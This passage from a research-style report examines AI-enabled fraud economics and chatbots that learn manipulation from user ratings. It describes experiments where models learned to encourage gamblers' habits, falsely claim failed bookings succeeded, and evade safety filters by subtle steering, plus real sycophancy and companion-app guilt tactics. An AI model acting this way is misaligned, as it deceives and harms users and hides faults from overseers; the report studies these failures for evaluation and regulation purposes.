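The true share of fraud that involves AI is probably much higher. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and someone deceived by a translated love letter cannot know that ChatGPT translated it, so SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. If the 34 insiders are typical of their industry, AI now plays at least a small part in most romance-baiting from Southeast Asia.

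AI could still have caused less than $893 million in losses, because a scammer who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar might have stolen the same sum without it. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI's section also covers fake profiles and fraud against businesses, so the figure does not measure personalised conversation. The higher average loss also does not show that AI makes fraud more effective, because the gangs that steal the most may have adopted it first.

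The totals for investment and romance fraud show that deceiving people is profitable, and the interviews show that much of it happens one conversation at a time. Neither shows how much more fraudsters make by using AI.

### Costs that remain

A fraudster gains little from persuading someone to pay if a bank can reverse the transfer. Herley points out that thieves who steal bank passwords still have to recruit and manage "mules", people who move the money through their own accounts. Cryptocurrency makes moving the money easier. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) reports that $11.366 billion of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, more than half of the total.

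Syndicates also still rely on people to extract the money. In all the accounts that Gressel and colleagues collected, senior specialists take over once a victim trusts the scammer, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work. Their labour is expensive, but the syndicate pays for it only once a target looks promising.

Payment checks and laundering fees reduce what the fraudster keeps:

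share of targets who must pay = cost per target ÷ (sum taken × share kept)

Suppose banks block half of all payments and launderers keep 30 per cent of the rest. The fraudster then keeps 35 per cent of the money, or an average of $700 from each $2,000 payment a victim tries to make. At 20 cents per target, the share of targets who must attempt a payment for the fraudster to break even rises from 0.01 to about 0.03 per cent. Payment checks still save many victims, but this roughly threefold increase is small compared with the hundredfold fall caused by cheaper labour.

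Account bans, by contrast, raise the cost of each target. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a social media or dating profile often cost $70 to $100 to set up. A $100 profile adds 20 cents per target if it reaches 500 people before the platform bans it, but $20 if it reaches only five. The $20 figure brings the threshold back to about 1 per cent, so fast bans could cancel the whole saving from automated conversation.

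The account is hard to detect that early. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, 18.8 per cent, but every flag from all three filters was a false alarm about an innocent message. The early stages of these scams consist of friendly conversation, so there was little to detect in any single message. Phishing emails are easier to detect because they have to contain a request. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, although the tests included only 18 legitimate emails.

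Platforms may do better by comparing evidence about accounts than by reading individual messages. OpenAI began investigating the network it described in July after a tip from WhatsApp. Bans by AI companies alone would achieve less, since a fraudster can switch to an open model on his own computers but still has to use the platforms his victims use, such as WhatsApp or Facebook.

Victims may also talk to someone who recognises the scam. Herley assumes that anyone who consults sensible relatives or friends will drop out. This is more likely in longer scams, because each week gives the victim another chance to mention the new acquaintance. If victims have a 5 per cent chance each week of being talked out of it, about a third will escape within eight weeks.

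Fraudsters therefore try to isolate their victims. In another case from February, OpenAI found scammers posing as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT to produce fake confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help. Herley notes that someone who has fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a related one, which makes earlier victims attractive targets. ASIS International reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion.

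Warnings can work even after a scam has begun. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes Operation Level Up, in which the FBI contacts people while fraudsters are still taking their money. The programme has notified over 8,000 victims since 2024 and has reportedly prevented more than $500 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person. Victims can also ask a chatbot for a second opinion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* relays OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. OpenAI based this estimate on its internal data, which can't include scams it failed to recognise.

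## Manipulation learned from user feedback without anyone intending it

A company can end up with a chatbot that manipulates people without anyone having decided that it should. If the company trains the chatbot on users' ratings, and some users give high ratings to replies that harm them, training will favour those replies. The company has already paid for the users, their data and the training to improve its product, so the manipulation costs it almost nothing extra. The objection from cost rests on the assumption that manipulation is a project someone decides on and pays for.

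### How ratings can reward manipulation

Suppose people rate a chatbot's replies out of 10, and someone who gambles too much asks whether to buy more lottery tickets. Honest advice to stop scores 7 with everyone. Encouragement scores 9 with a few users and 3 with the rest. The few are gameable users, meaning that a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. If they make up 2 per cent of users, the average ratings are:

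| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.00 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Encourages gameable users and is honest with the rest | 7.04 |

The chatbot gets the highest average rating by telling the two groups apart, but it can misjudge some users and still gain. Encouragement raises the rating by 2 points if the user is gameable and lowers it by 4 if not. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, it raises the expected rating when 2p > 4(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds.

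When 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds that any one user is gameable start at 1 to 49 and have to reach 2 to 1. The clues about that user must therefore be 98 times as common among gameable users as among others. A stored profile that describes someone as easily led might be strong enough evidence, but a few remarks in a first conversation usually won't be.

### Training on simulated users

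Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The current version of the model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
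3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They train the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

This setup imitates a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on live conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this because it can learn from separate good and bad examples, whereas older methods need two replies to the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the model being trained could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

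In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave gameable feedback. The researchers used four settings:

| Setting | How feedback rewards harm | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about problems such as gambling, smoking or anger | Users like replies that support the habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that fails | Users dislike hearing about the error and can't see the tool fail | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
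| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Users who try it have a good experience and rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| Political questions | Users like agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training only on the best conversations, an alternative method, produced similar results more slowly.

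The booking setting doesn't depend on an unusually vulnerable user. Almost anyone would give a thumbs-up to a booking confirmation if they learned only later, at the airport, that the booking didn't exist. But many people would resent being encouraged in an addiction, so the researchers also tested the therapy setting with a mixture of users.

### When 2 per cent of users are gameable

In the mixed version, each conversation began with notes on the user, like those in a chatbot's memory. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers gave it two profiles that differed only in these traits, it encouraged the gameable user and tried to help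 the other.

A group this small can have a large influence because the training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations. The positive examples are the top sixteenth, or 6.25 per cent, of all conversations. If every conversation with a gameable user scored near the top, that 2 per cent could supply up to about a third of the positive examples. Real feedback may be just as unrepresentative, since most people never rate a reply.

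The notes arguably made it obvious to the model whom to manipulate, so Williams and colleagues also tested other clues, in mixtures where half of the users were gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this meaningless difference even faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

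In another version, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. If those rates stayed the same when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, about 93 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with non-gameable users, who disliked them. Training on their ratings would then discourage the behaviour unless the model could distinguish the groups more accurately. The tests in which half the users were gameable therefore don't show that a model could identify a 2 per cent minority from conversation alone. Notes from earlier conversations, or separate model weights for each user, would make identifying them easier.

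Williams and colleagues also took a model trained on a mixture of users, 10 per cent of them gameable, and had it write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it often described deceiving people for their own benefit. This behaviour would harm users whatever the model intended, but the transcripts don't establish that it intended to manipulate anyone. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model arrives at its answer, and the researchers pressed the model hard in their prompt to explain its motives.

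### Remedies that failed or only partly worked

The researchers tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training, up to 75 per cent of the training data in some runs, but this had little effect. The examples came from general conversations, so a model could learn to behave well in those and still exploit the situations in which users rewarded harm.

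They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In three versions, they gave it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to suggest reasons not to book, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect this, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions were to treat hiding errors as deception. A company that used this filter would find fewer lies and might conclude that it had solved the problem.

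In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed for a different reason. It removed most openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Each might look acceptable to a reviewer, but together they taught the model to support whatever the user wanted.

### Why average benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from it. Mixing in safety examples could make a model score better than before without making it much less harmful in the therapy setting.

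The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. They don't include users such as a lonely gambler described as trusting the chatbot completely. Even if a test included such users in realistic numbers, its average result could hide the problem. If 20 of 1,000 test users were gameable and the model went from harming none of them to harming all of them, the overall rate of harm would rise by only 2 percentage points.

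A company could find the behaviour by reporting results for each kind of user separately, but it would have to know which kinds to compare. The experiment with favourite colours shows how difficult this could be, because nobody would think to test whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who like red.

### Limits of the simulations

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiments show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are or how consistently real people would reward the same replies. The setup was also unrealistic in that the booking tool always failed and users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. The models were small, and newer ones might resist the training better or learn to exploit users faster.

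Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful. These results leave open the more worrying possibility that a system could act in a way that earns a poor rating at first but makes the user easier to please a month later.

An earlier simulation of recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, suggests how that could happen. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise it over the long term. The long-term version pushed users' tastes towards ones that made their choices easier to predict, and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-term version. But judged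 by users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term version. Discouraging this manipulation with a penalty for changing tastes raised the long-term version's score on original tastes to 6.21, but lowered its engagement by about 30 per cent, to 5.28. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement, and they note that this may not be true of real users.

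### What real products have shown

Evidence from real products shows that companies train on users' reactions, that this can make chatbots too agreeable, and that users sometimes approve of harmful conversations. This evidence does not show a model learning to single out particular users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users added to its replies. Users added hearts to about 0.1 per cent of messages, often in conversations about bonding with the AI or at the end of a friendly chat. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. In live tests with randomly assigned users, giving the heart model a small weight increased the hearts users gave by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight increased them by 28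 per cent.

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in separate tests. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, it repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had apparently learned that people give hearts when they say goodbye. This is a harmless example of the problem in Williams and colleagues' experiments, since the model raised its score without becoming more useful. The results describe a general change in the chatbot's behaviour, and it is impossible to tell from an increase in average hearts whether it treated vulnerable people differently.

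#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

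The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

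OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the benchmarks in the simulations. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but a trial that measures approval cannot catch a fault that users approve of. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

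The model became more agreeable across the product, so the episode shows a general tendency. OpenAI says users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence they did so broadly. The change was widespread, which helped the company notice it within days. If the model had flattered only one user in 50, ordinary monitoring might have missed it.

#### Companion apps and goodbyes

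*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
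| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, and role-playing physically holding the user back.

The apps replied to new accounts or fresh conversations after only four exchanges, when they had hardly any information about the person, so the audit measured their default behaviour rather than targeting. It also can't show where that behaviour came from. Developers may have instructed the models to keep people talking, the models may have copied clingy characters from fiction, or training on engagement may have rewarded the replies. In 2023, researchers at Chai described training their chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public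 benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but a single example can't establish that its business model is the reason.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics also increased engagement, but by less.

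The researchers attribute the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite. Training a system to maximise messages would reward all of these replies, but in a later experiment the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

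These replies required no profile of the user. They fit this report's definition of manipulation more clearly than most of the persuasion experiments do, because they use guilt or withheld information to override a decision the user has already announced.

#### Harmful conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

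About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) could severely distort someone's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already believed, such as a theory that relatives and officials were conspiring against them, rather than by inventing facts. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

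The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a lower share, often because the users already regretted what they did. Users can penalise harm only if they notice it before rating the conversation.

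This supports the assumption behind Williams and colleagues' simulations that some real people reward replies that may harm them, but it doesn't show that such ratings caused the harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select replies did not substantially change how many were disempowering. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke such replies, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The result suggests that other training goals can offset the incentive to win users' approval without eliminating disempowering replies.

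Disempowerment was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, and about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. This could be because vulnerable people ask different questions, rather than because Claude targeted them. Someone in a crisis is more likely to ask a chatbot what to do, and Claude might have given anyone else the same answer. To detect targeting, the researchers would have had to send the same request with different information about the user. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether Claude's behaviour towards a person changed over time.

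### The European ban on manipulative AI

A provider that ignores these problems saves money on testing and may gain engagement, so its restraint depends partly on the legal penalties it could face. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited two relevant kinds of AI system. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

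Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A reply that keeps someone in an app for another 80 seconds would not normally qualify on its own, although harm can accumulate, according to the Act's explanatory recitals. Encouraging a gambling addict to keep betting is much more likely to qualify. The second ban does not list gullibility as a weakness, so it might not protect the people whom Williams and colleagues' model singled out.

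The bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, and under the recitals they can apply even if the provider did not intend significant harm. But a provider could use the phrase "purposefully manipulative" to argue that behaviour its model picked up in training had no purpose. A regulator would also have to show that the system changed a user's behaviour, which is difficult when users ask for the advice and thank the chatbot for it.

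The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025, but many member states had not named the responsible authorities by then. No regulator had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million that year, but for breaking privacy rules and failing to check users' ages.

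What the ban adds to a provider's costs depends mainly on the chance of being caught:

expected cost per user = chance of a fine × size of the fine ÷ number of users

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion and 100 million European users, the maximum fine would be €700 million. A 1 per cent annual chance of paying it has an expected cost of 7 cents per user, which probably would not change the company's behaviour. A 20 per cent chance has an expected cost of €1.40 per user, which might, because it is more than the $1 or so that a free ChatGPT user reportedly brings in each year from advertising.

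### Auditing conversations that differ for each user

Regulators can inspect an advertisement because many people see the same one, but chatbot conversations are private and no two are alike. Outsiders can open test accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and this works well for behaviour that every new user sees. It would miss a model that behaves badly only towards people with a certain history, unless the test accounts happened to share that history.

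The company has the real conversations and could look for patterns in them. Williams and colleagues argue that only the organisation that trains a model can properly check for this kind of behaviour, because the check requires situations like those in the training data. Language models have made such checks cheap. Reviewing a million conversations of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $6,000 at a price of $2 per million tokens read.

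Accuracy is harder to achieve. Suppose an AI judge recognises 90 per cent of severe cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or 760 in a million. The judge would flag 684 of those, along with nearly 10,000 other conversations, so only about 1 flag in 16 would be correct. To sort them out, someone would have to read private conversations, many of them from people in distress.

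Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and gives researchers summaries instead of transcripts. This protects users, but the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. On a test set, over 95 per cent of their classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. This is accurate enough to find broad patterns, but confusing "moderate" with "severe" could greatly change the estimate for something so rare. Outsiders also can't check the results without access to the same data.

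A company could test for targeting by replaying real requests with each user's stored profile swapped for another person's. If one pair of replies cost 1 cent to generate and compare, 10,000 pairs would cost $100. A model that exploited 2 per cent of users because of their profiles should give safer answers to nearly 200 of those requests after the swap. The test would miss targeting based on clues in the request itself. It would also need a judge that can recognise subtle steering, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do in the booking experiment.
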